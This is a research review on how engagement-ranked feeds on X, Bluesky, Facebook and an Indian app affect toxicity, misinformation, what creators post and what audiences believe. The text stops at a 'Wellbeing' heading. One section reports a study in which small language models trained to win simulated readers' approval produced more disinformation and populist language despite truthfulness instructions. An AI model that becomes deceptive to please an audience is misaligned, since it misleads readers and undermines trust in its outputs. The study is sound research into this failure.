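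The tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. Ranked tweets also expressed more sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility towards political opponents, by 0.22 to 0.24 standard deviations. The results were similar when a language model, GPT-4, rated the tweets, so they don't just reflect how partisans read one another.

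The effects on readers were smaller and more mixed. Ranked tweets made people angrier (by 0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09), but also happier (0.12). People were slightly keener to see more tweets like them (0.06). However, political tweets were angrier in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed (by 0.75), and people were less keen to see more of them (by 0.18). The evidence of harm is therefore clearest for political tweets, whether harm means a worse mood or a feed people don't want.

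These are reactions to single tweets, and the anger may be brief. But the comparison may understate how much ranking changes what people see in the long run, because ranking had already influenced the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may have learned to write the kinds of tweets it ranks highly.

### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Outsiders can't change X's ranking, but Bluesky lets anyone build a feed. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, took advantage of this during the eight weeks around the American presidential election of November 2024. They randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all of them Democrats or Republicans, to three feeds:

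- The engagement feed drew on the posts that had won the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and favoured those that each user seemed most likely to react to.
- The chronological feed served as the comparison.
- The "diversified extremity" feed lowered toxic posts, raised constructive ones and limited people who post a great deal. Anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1%, became less likely to appear near the top. The count started again each day.

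According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. If the chronological feed had 20 such posts in every 100, the engagement feed would have had about 27 before the election and 36 after it. Both feeds drew on the same platform in the same weeks, so a general rise in political talk doesn't by itself explain the wider gap.

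Outrage and politics aren't harmful in themselves, but toxic political posts also became more common in the engagement feed. The effect on the worst posts could be larger than measured, because the team filtered out hate speech before ranking. People with the engagement feed also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. This counts as harm because it is a false belief, though the harm may be mild.

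The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern University presents this as a way to reduce toxicity without driving users away. The experiment is weak evidence that users would stay, since participants had to log in twice a day and keep the feed they were given. The diversified feed also changed several things at once, so it is hard to know whether the limit on frequent posters caused much of the difference.

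None of the feeds significantly changed what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. In the toxicity-hiding experiment, by contrast, users' own posts became less toxic on Facebook and Twitter. The lack of a significant change here is limited evidence that creators don't respond to ranking, because the experiment changed participants' feeds but not those of most of their followers. An angry post would therefore have received about as many likes as before. Participants also had to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, which may have reduced differences in how active they were.

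### Why a few replies can shape a feed

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a ranked feed would contain so many political posts that people don't want. In September and October 2024, the researchers studied 715 American users of X, chosen to match the country in ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, humility and hedonism. The researchers then compared these answers with the values expressed in the posts in the person's ranked and chronological feeds.

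Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values. But Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to enter the ranked feed than posts that matched them.

Replies seem to be the reason. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch was clearest in posts that people replied to, often to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's formula has given them a large weight. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), Li and Gao put the value of a reply in 2023 at 27 likes, half the NYU center's figure. Even at that lower value, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total weight if all other interactions were likes. X may have used different weights by late 2024, but with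 weights like these, a user who mostly likes agreeable posts can end up with a feed full of things to argue with.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that replies caused the mismatch. However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has confirmed much of the explanation. In August 2026, Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. According to Bier, the company had recently multiplied the value of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold. This is an insider's summary without published data.

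Content that conflicts with someone's values isn't necessarily harmful, either. A person who values tradition may be glad to read a good argument against it. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues built feeds that rank posts by users' stated values. These feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers, in which people see only what already fits their values.

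### The average hides large differences between users

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) studied the platform X without human participants. From 5 to 28 November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts, each controlled by the language model GPT-4o playing one of 14 invented Americans. On each account, the model chose people to follow from X's suggestions, then browsed eight times a day, half the time in the ranked feed and half in the chronological one. It could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The study recorded more than 200,000 post views.

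The table shows what share of the feed each kind of post made up, averaged over all accounts. The last two columns show how much larger or smaller that share was in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +80% | no clear change |
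| Sets groups against each other | 14.0% | 18.5% | +37% | +26% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | no clear change | −17% |

The ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39% on average, but the whole increase was in the feeds of left-leaning accounts. Epstein and colleagues also found that the mismatch with users' values was stronger among Democrats. Arguing can't fully explain the difference, because the AI agents never wrote replies. Left-leaning accounts may follow few right-leaning authors, so ranking that shows everyone more right-leaning posts would change their feeds the most.

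Percentages like these also depend on the starting point. A rise from 3% to 5.4% is an increase of 80%, while a fall from 5.6% to 5.4% is a decrease of about 4%. So the two groups could see the same share of toxic content in their ranked feeds and still have very different amplification.

I would trust the direction of these results more than their size.

The instructions encouraged the agents to react to at least one post in five, far more often than most users do. The accounts were also new, so X had little history to use.

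The extra right-leaning content fits an older result. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used an experiment in which Twitter had randomly given some users a chronological feed. They found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning publishers, as Moehring (2023) recounts in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, but they found no evidence that it favoured far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranking showed people more partisan tweets, but both can be true because a feed can pick out the angriest tweets of moderate politicians without favouring any extreme party.

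*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* describes an experiment in India where differences between users were also large. From February through December 2023, about 2 million users of a TikTok-like app received random posts while 6 million kept the ranked feed. The main analysis covers about 232,000 active Hindi-language users.

Showing users random posts reduced the number of toxic posts that the average user viewed in a month by 27%, from 19 to about 14. But it also reduced the time people spent on the app by 35%, from nearly seven hours a month to about four and a half, which would be expensive for a company that depends on advertising. Part of the drop in toxic posts came from people viewing 14% fewer posts overall. The toxic share of what they viewed fell by only about 15%.

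Among the fifth of users who had previously seen the largest share of toxic content, those without ranking viewed 49% fewer toxic posts than those with the ranked feed, who viewed 38 a month. Among the fifth who had seen the smallest share, users viewed 13 a month without ranking and 10 with it. Ranking had been showing more toxic posts to people with a history of viewing them and, to a lesser extent, fewer to everyone else.

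To choose the "random" posts, the software gave each user a random set of tastes close to the average user's and then picked posts to match. The experiment therefore shows the effect of tailoring a feed to each person, and is less direct evidence of how ranked feeds differ from the full range of posts on the app.

### Unreliable news follows a different pattern

The same ranking formula can affect toxic posts and false posts differently. Li and Gao examined 40 million posts about the 2024 election and classified those with links by the reputation of the linked website. Posts that linked to low-credibility sites had about a third as many views on average as posts that linked to mainstream news. This method covers only 2.2% of the posts, and it measures a publisher's record, not whether a particular claim is true.

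Low-credibility posts did draw a different mix of reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, they averaged 1.6 replies, 3.7 retweets and 8.1 likes, compared with 2.1, 3.2 and 8.0 for credible posts. With the 2023 weights that Li and Gao use (13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like), these numbers add up to about 29 points for the low-credibility post and 36 for the credible one. If a reply counted no more than a like, the totals would be 8.6 and 8.3, and the low-credibility post would lead. (A real score uses predictions for each viewer, not totals.)

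A large weight on replies therefore holds back unreliable news, but if Epstein and colleagues are right, it also promotes posts that people want to argue with. A company that changes the weight may reduce one harm and increase the other.

Li and Gao suggest lowering the score of any post that seems likely to attract few replies and quotes, even if it might get many likes and retweets. In their simulation of X's ranking, this reduced low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to about 8%. Changing the weights was less useful. About three-quarters of the 2,083 alternative sets of weights gave low-credibility posts more exposure relative to credible ones. X itself had cut the reply weight to 5 by August 2026, but this made no clear difference.

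The proposal treats replies as a sign of thought, but many may come from irritation. It could therefore promote ragebait, and a simulation that sorts posts only by credibility wouldn't detect this. Li and Gao also compare scoring formulas with one another, not with a chronological feed, so their results don't show whether X's ranking amplifies misinformation.

Moehring estimated what would happen on Reddit's largest politics forum if each user's feed were tailored to get as many comments as possible. Moving a post from second place to first on the forum raised its comments by about 44%. Under the tailored feed, users who usually commented on credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who preferred less credible publishers would see even more of them. As in India, personalization would widen the gap between users.

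Moehring also tested a feed that takes publishers' credibility into account. Promoting credible publishers as much as possible would reduce engagement by 5%. But a feed that reduced engagement by only 2% would raise the share of the average user's engagement that goes to credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. These estimates come from a model of past comments, and users might behave differently in a real feed.

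### What people seek out for themselves

Ranking is only one reason people see hostile posts. Milli and colleagues had each participant rate roughly 20 tweets, then made a feed of the ten that the person most wanted to see. This stated-preference feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

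So people object to hostility mostly when they or their allies are the target. The team also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Either kind of feed might work better on a real platform, which could choose from thousands of tweets. Half of the study's small pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

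The Indian experiment also found a demand for toxic posts. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they saw. Those who had previously seen the most toxic content reduced their viewing the most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are hard to change. That may be right, but years of ranked feeds could have helped to form those tastes, and an experiment on existing users can't separate that influence from the tastes they started with.

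Critics of YouTube often attributed to ranking what was better explained by viewers' demand. In the late 2010s, they claimed that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often arrived through links on other websites or through their own subscriptions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from Americans' browsing records. In 2024, they used automated accounts to compare what real people watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations alone. For heavy viewers of partisan channels, the recommendations led to less partisan videos than the viewers chose for themselves. These findings are good reasons to doubt the rabbit-hole story for full-length videos, though they may not apply to an endless feed of short clips.

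### How far the results from X extend

X is unusual in three ways that give hostile political posts more chances to spread. People go there to discuss politics, its ranking formula has given replies a large weight, and in the 2023 version about half of the candidate posts for a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. The studies also may not describe X today, because they used data from 2023 and 2024, before the company changed how it treats replies.

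In the Bluesky experiment, a fairly simple engagement feed also amplified outrage, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to X's code. But Bluesky's users resemble X's in their interest in politics, and the experiment took place around an election. On the Indian app, politics was the least popular genre, yet tailoring the feed still increased the number of toxic posts the average user viewed.

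The clearest evidence against generalizing comes from Facebook and Instagram. When Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some users to chronological feeds during the 2020 American election, those users saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less incivility. Facebook's ranking had apparently been showing users more incivility but less unreliable news. Meta, which owns both platforms, had temporary measures against misinformation in place at the time, which may explain part of the difference.

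## Does the supply of content become more harmful over time?

Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts by creators who had spent years learning what the ranked feed rewarded, so such an experiment can't detect a change in the supply. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about platforms overlook how ranking changes the supply. The commentary describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people who post learn which messages ranking rewards, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Researchers usually study whether a ranked feed changes the person who views it. Clementson wants them to also study how repeated ranking changes the messages that anyone could view.

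If this is right, short experiments could show little effect on people's opinions even while the supply gets worse. But they would show the same if the supply were not changing, so the claim needs evidence about creators. The supply can get worse either because the same creators post more harmful content or because more of the content comes from creators who are more harmful.

### What creators learn from likes

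*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, examined whether people post more outrage when others reward it. It used 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 Twitter users. About half of these users had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about an airline passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. A classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified tweets that expressed moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

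Users expressed 2–3% more outrage the day after their outraged tweets earned twice as many likes and shares as usual. At that rate, someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day would post one extra for about every four days of doubled feedback. The estimate adjusts for how often users tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer. Brady and colleagues suggest that these users had already adjusted, so the daily figure understates how much they had learned in total. If so, each user's outrage would rise for a while and then level off, and outrage across the platform would keep rising only if new users joined or the rewards grew.

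A scandal could produce the same pattern without any learning, since it brings more likes one day and gives people more to be angry about the next. But the result held when the researchers allowed for events on particular days. Positive feedback also led to more outrage in two experiments they ran with 240 people on a simulated Twitter. So the effect is probably real, though small.

People also learn from what they see others do. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, expressed more outrage than their own views would predict, and they responded less to likes. Ranking could therefore affect what people write by changing how many likes they get and whose posts they read. There is some experimental evidence that what people read matters, since people on Facebook and Twitter wrote less toxic posts when a browser extension hid toxic posts from them. However, the engagement-ranked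 feed on Bluesky didn't detectably change what its users posted.

This learning does not depend on engagement ranking. Users of a chronological feed also get likes and can learn from them in the same way. Ranking strengthens the learning only if it gets outraged posts more likes by showing them to more people.

### Which accounts get seen

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, comparing accounts instead of tweets. It matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. In the chronological feeds, six of the ten accounts that reached the most participants belonged to news organisations, including the Associated Press and the BBC. None of the six was in the top ten for the ranked feeds, where partisan commentators did much better. Elon Musk,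 who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, came first in both. His tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179.

Accounts gained more visibility from ranking if they posted more agitating content, or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Right-leaning accounts gained more than others, but this advantage disappeared after adjustment for Musk's attention, verification and posting style. Accounts that posted more about politics lost visibility, so agitation seems to have helped rather than political content as such.

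This is evidence about exposure. For the supply to change, accounts would also have to respond to the ranking. An account that ranking favours might gain followers, earn more and post more, while a newspaper whose tweets no longer reach anyone might put less effort into them. Efstratiou and colleagues note that the company later introduced payments, which adds to the incentive to post. But their data cover less than three weeks, too short to show whether agitators multiplied. They also present the study as a description of what users saw, which reflects users' own tastes as well as the ranking.

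### How publishers and parties reacted to Facebook in 2018

The most direct testimony that ranking changed what creators make comes from inside Facebook. In 2018 the company began to favour posts that prompted comments and reshares, saying it wanted friends and family to interact more. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained internal memos in which the company's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Some European political parties told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers found that publishers and parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism".

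Some of the people doing this were unhappy about it. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said the change to Facebook's News Feed had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, said that the articles that went viral after the change featured junk science, gross pictures and disturbing news, and that staff felt pressure to make bad content.

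A Facebook spokesperson rejected the idea that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The claim in the memos is narrower. The parties said they had changed their posts because of the new ranking, and a trend that began decades earlier doesn't explain why they would say so.

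Still, parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and those that complained may not be typical. Their complaints also don't measure what they posted. Törnberg (2025) cites a comparison of European Parliament campaign posts that found more negativity in 2019 than in 2014. That fits the parties' account, but the Brexit referendum, held between the two elections, could also explain the increase.

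If the parties were telling the truth, they deliberately changed their strategy within a year or so, and the change didn't depend on more negative parties displacing the others. The damage might also be easier to reverse, because the parties could choose to change back.

### Long-run trends in rudeness

The best long-run evidence of learning concerns politicians. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored the toxicity of 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress from 2009 to 2019 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose from 11.8 to 14.5, an increase of 23%. Most tweets remained fairly polite, and their overall emotional tone became less negative, so measuring only negativity would have suggested an improvement.

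By the model's estimate, a tweet scoring 100 for rudeness got ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one scoring 0. Very few tweets score near 100, but the same estimate implies that a tweet scoring 10 points higher than another, a more realistic difference, got about 26% more retweets. The retweet ratio between the two extremes grew from about 2 in 2009 to nearly 15 in 2019.

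Frimer and colleagues then looked for signs that politicians had learned from this. They compared each run of 50 tweets with the next 50 from the same account. When rudeness had earned unusually many likes or retweets in one run, the account was ruder in the next. Adjusting for the growing reward in likes removed 74% of the ten-year rise in incivility, and adjusting for the reward in retweets removed all of it. These adjustments are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two things that grew steadily over the decade would tend to account for each other statistically.

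Politicians may also mistake a high number of likes for broad approval, and so learn to write tweets that most readers dislike. In supplementary studies, the more likes a tweet had received, the less people outside Twitter liked it. Frimer and colleagues' explanation is that people retweet rude posts because they are entertaining, so many more users see them, and the posts get more likes in total even if a smaller share of those users approve.

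A rough calculation suggests that politicians resisted most of this pressure. The incivility scores of their tweets had a standard deviation of about 10 points. If retweets rise with incivility at the estimated rate, the average score weighted by retweets would have been about 0.7 points above the plain average in 2009 and 2.7 points above it in 2019. If politicians had imitated their most retweeted tweets once a month, moving their average a tenth of the way toward the weighted average each time, incivility would have risen by about 20 points over the decade. It rose by 2.7. Either politicians copy their most retweeted tweets very loosely, or something, perhaps the disapproval of voters and colleagues, held them back.

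Tweets by ordinary Americans also became ruder. In random samples of about 100,000 tweets a year, the average score rose from 21.1 to 27.0. But each sample contained different people, so the increase may have come from ruder users joining.

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, by Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), presents contrary evidence. They examined conversations on eight platforms over 34 years, beginning with Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Across platforms and over time, longer conversations were more toxic, but conversations did not necessarily become more toxic as they went on, and toxic comments did not always drive people away. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour affects the tone of online discussion more than changes in platforms or social norms do.

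Usenet had no engagement ranking, so ranking evidently isn't needed to produce these patterns. That counts against the more dramatic claims about how feeds have changed public discussion. But the total amount of toxicity can still grow while the patterns stay the same. If long arguments are always more toxic than short ones, and ranking leads people to start more long arguments, the total will rise even though each argument unfolds as it would have in 1995.

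The two studies also concern different people. A member of Congress has staff who can track engagement and a career that depends on attention, while someone arguing in a comment thread mostly wants to win the argument. Selection should affect professional creators most, so politicians are a poor guide to how everyone else responds. Professional creators produce only a tiny part of the supply, but their content reaches many people.

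### When language models write the posts

Judging by the figures for Congress, people seem to copy successful posts loosely. A company can instead train a language model on successful posts, which should reproduce their traits much more faithfully. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

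For the social-media part of the study, a model wrote competing posts about each of 1,024 news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers, each with a different biography, who commented on the posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the post that most readers had chosen. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The trained model then wrote posts about 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked them for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Two parallel experiments used sales pitches for electronics and campaign statements for congressional candidates.

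El and Zou emphasise that when Qwen was trained with text feedback, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means that simulated readers preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. Disinformation rose from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%.

The other two tasks showed smaller relative increases. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of contests after training with text feedback, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. With the simpler method, populist language in Qwen's campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% and disinformation from 5.7% to 7.0%. Across all tasks, models and methods, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

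Both exceptions were in social media. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, although readers preferred them. El and Zou also repeated the whole study with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The table gives the social-media results for both audiences.

| Model | Training | Audience | Contests won | Change in disinformation |
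|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Chosen posts only | Biographies | 55% | +139% |
| Qwen | With text feedback | Biographies | 58% | +189% |
| Llama | Chosen posts only | Biographies | 53% | −15% |
| Llama | With text feedback | Biographies | 52% | −29% |
| Qwen | Chosen posts only | Demographics | 52% | −12% |
| Qwen | With text feedback | Demographics | 56% | +77% |
| Llama | Chosen posts only | Demographics | 55% | −25% |
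| Llama | With text feedback | Demographics | 56% | −3% |

The trained models won more than half the time in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three. The smallest changes could be due to chance. A model can therefore learn to please an audience without making more things up, and one that makes up a lot before training, as Llama did, may even make up less afterward. Populism and misleading sales claims increased with both audiences. El and Zou suggest that such language appeals to almost everyone, while the appeal of disinformation may depend on a reader's outlook and experience, and only the biographies describe those.

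The simulated readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they could not detect and reject invented details. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise fabrication and penalise it. Their only test with people used sales pitches, and participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. This result confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that deception was the reason.

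Some of the disinformation is also minor. For example, one post about a bombing said 80 people had died, when the article had reported at least 78. When only 2% to 5% of a model's posts are false, a few mistakes by the checker can greatly change the measured rate. El and Zou compared the checker's verdicts with human judgement on just 20 examples for each kind of harm, too few to detect an error rate of one in a hundred.

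I'd call this a good demonstration that selection for approval can make a model more deceptive, and poor evidence of how often it will.

A field study of LinkedIn linked AI writing to higher engagement, but did not show that AI-written posts do harm. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with software that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily AI wrote or edited a text. When they compared posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, which would add up to about 16% across the full scale.

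AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and these two differences accounted for most of their advantage in engagement. They also asked readers more often to comment, share or follow. Such requests resemble the tricks in Immorlica and colleagues' model and were associated with more engagement, but they explained only a small part of the advantage.

Wu and colleagues also divided each LinkedIn user's posting history into two halves. Users who clearly increased their use of AI got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half and posted 10.7% more often, for about 17% more engagement in total. Users whose AI use hardly changed posted 5.7% less. If this continues, AI-assisted posts will make up a growing share of LinkedIn even if nobody else starts using AI. However, the study didn't randomly assign users to use AI, and someone making a new effort on LinkedIn might both start using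 AI and post more.

It is unclear whether this makes the supply more harmful. People say in surveys that they dislike low-quality AI content, or "slop", and longer posts take more time to read. But the heaviest users of AI wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the lightest users, so the spread of AI might make LinkedIn less quarrelsome.

Video feeds may contain far more of it. Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reports that Kapwing, a video-editing software company, studied 10,742 videos and classified 59% of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk, about three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. The study measured only once what new accounts see, so it can't show whether the share is rising or how much of TikTok's whole supply is junk.

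### Ruling out other causes

A rise in harmful content could come from nastier politics, a change in who is posting, or looser moderation. Frimer and colleagues' study addresses the first two better than most studies do.

Frimer and colleagues found no rise in incivility in speeches on the floor of Congress between 1995 and 2020, or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016. If politics in general had become nastier, politicians should have become ruder there too, so this is good evidence that something about Twitter mattered. However, politicians may have moved their insults to Twitter from other places, and Congress's rules against personal attacks may have kept floor speeches civil. Politics also played some part in the rise on Twitter, which was steepest among liberal Democrats, mostly because of their reactions to Donald Trump.

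Researchers can separate learning from a change in who is posting by following the same accounts over time. Incivility in tweets by members of Congress rose by 0.33 points a year overall, and by 0.23 points after adjusting for each politician's usual level. So roughly 70% of the rise seems to have happened within accounts. The rest could reflect ruder politicians replacing politer ones, or gaps in the data, since Twitter let researchers download only the latest 3,240 tweets from each account.

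Deleted posts are harder to account for. Platforms and authors delete offensive posts, and older posts have had more time to be deleted. A collection made today could therefore show rising toxicity even if people had always written the same amount of toxic content. Avoiding this requires an archive saved around the time the posts were written.

Even a rise that passes all these checks might be due to likes and retweets rather than ranking. Twitter's feed was mainly chronological until 2016, so ranking can't explain any earlier rise among members of Congress. Changes to a ranking formula offer a better test. If Facebook's 2018 formula made parties more negative, their posts there should have become less negative after the company cut the weight of reshares in 2020, relative to their press releases from the same months. X recently changed how it values replies, which allows another test. If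 creators respond to ranking, they should now be writing less ragebait, as well as reaching fewer people with it.

There is fairly strong evidence that creators learn from rewards, and reasonable evidence that this has made some professional creators ruder. Engagement ranking may plausibly have made the supply of content as a whole more harmful, but this is largely untested. Most of the evidence concerns outrage and rudeness, not false claims or wasted time.

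An experiment could settle much of this by assigning authors, instead of viewers, to different rankings. A platform would choose some authors at random, give their hostile posts less reach than usual for several months and compare their posts with those of other authors. Since authors also copy each other, the platform would do better to assign whole communities that rarely interact with one another, such as towns or language groups.

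## Are audiences measurably worse off?

Even if creators learn to post angrier material, it may not harm their audiences. To find out, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure how this affects them. Most such experiments have focused on politics. Fewer have measured wellbeing, and hardly any have measured whether people regret the time they spent.

### Political attitudes

The best-known null result comes from an experiment during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the study found no significant change in how far apart people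 were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, reducing reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change political attitudes either.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had used the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off separately.

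The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. Only the first two results for switching ranking on are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

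Of the people who switched ranking on, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The changes seem to have been mainly among Republicans and independents.

The two experiments conflict less than the headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues tested only switching ranking off, which didn't change attitudes in their study or in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X. Neither team found any effect on dislike of the other party. Gauthier and colleagues also found that switching ranking on can change people's opinions about policy and the news.

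Turning ranking off may not undo the effects of turning it on, because a ranked feed can change whom people follow. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed come from political activists. The ranked feed raises this to 20, partly by showing posts from activists the user hadn't heard of, and the user follows a few of them. After switching back to the chronological feed, the user might still see 16. An experiment that starts with long-time users of the ranked feed would compare 20 with 16 and miss most of the original increase from 10 to 20.

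Similarly, on X, about 12% of the people who had switched ranking on followed a conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that if the first group had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the second group did, though this estimate comes from a small number of people who installed a browser extension. Switching ranking off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

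Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in personality. Chance is a less likely explanation. If switching ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, conservative views should have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. Instead, they rose by an estimated 0.02, and the reported p-value suggests a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

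None of this shows that anyone was worse off. A person who comes to care more about inflation and crime hasn't been harmed. Acquiring a false belief would count as harm, but the survey questions were mostly about opinions. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations, which might leave people less well informed, but none of the main outcomes tested knowledge.

Directly changing how many hostile posts people see can change how much they dislike the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked American users' X feeds for a week in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight traits, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. A browser extension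 pushed the flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds. Comparison groups kept their usual feeds, and 1,256 people finished the study.

People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. That comparison makes a small change sound large, but the effect is noticeable for a one-week intervention.

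The extension cut exposure to flagged posts by 91%, far more than a switch between X's own feeds would. That difference may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on dislike of the other party. But participants who saw only 23% more flagged posts changed by about as much in the opposite direction, so the size of the change in exposure can't fully explain the result. Both estimates also have margins of error of about two degrees, so the experiment can't show how the effect grows with exposure.

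### Wellbeing

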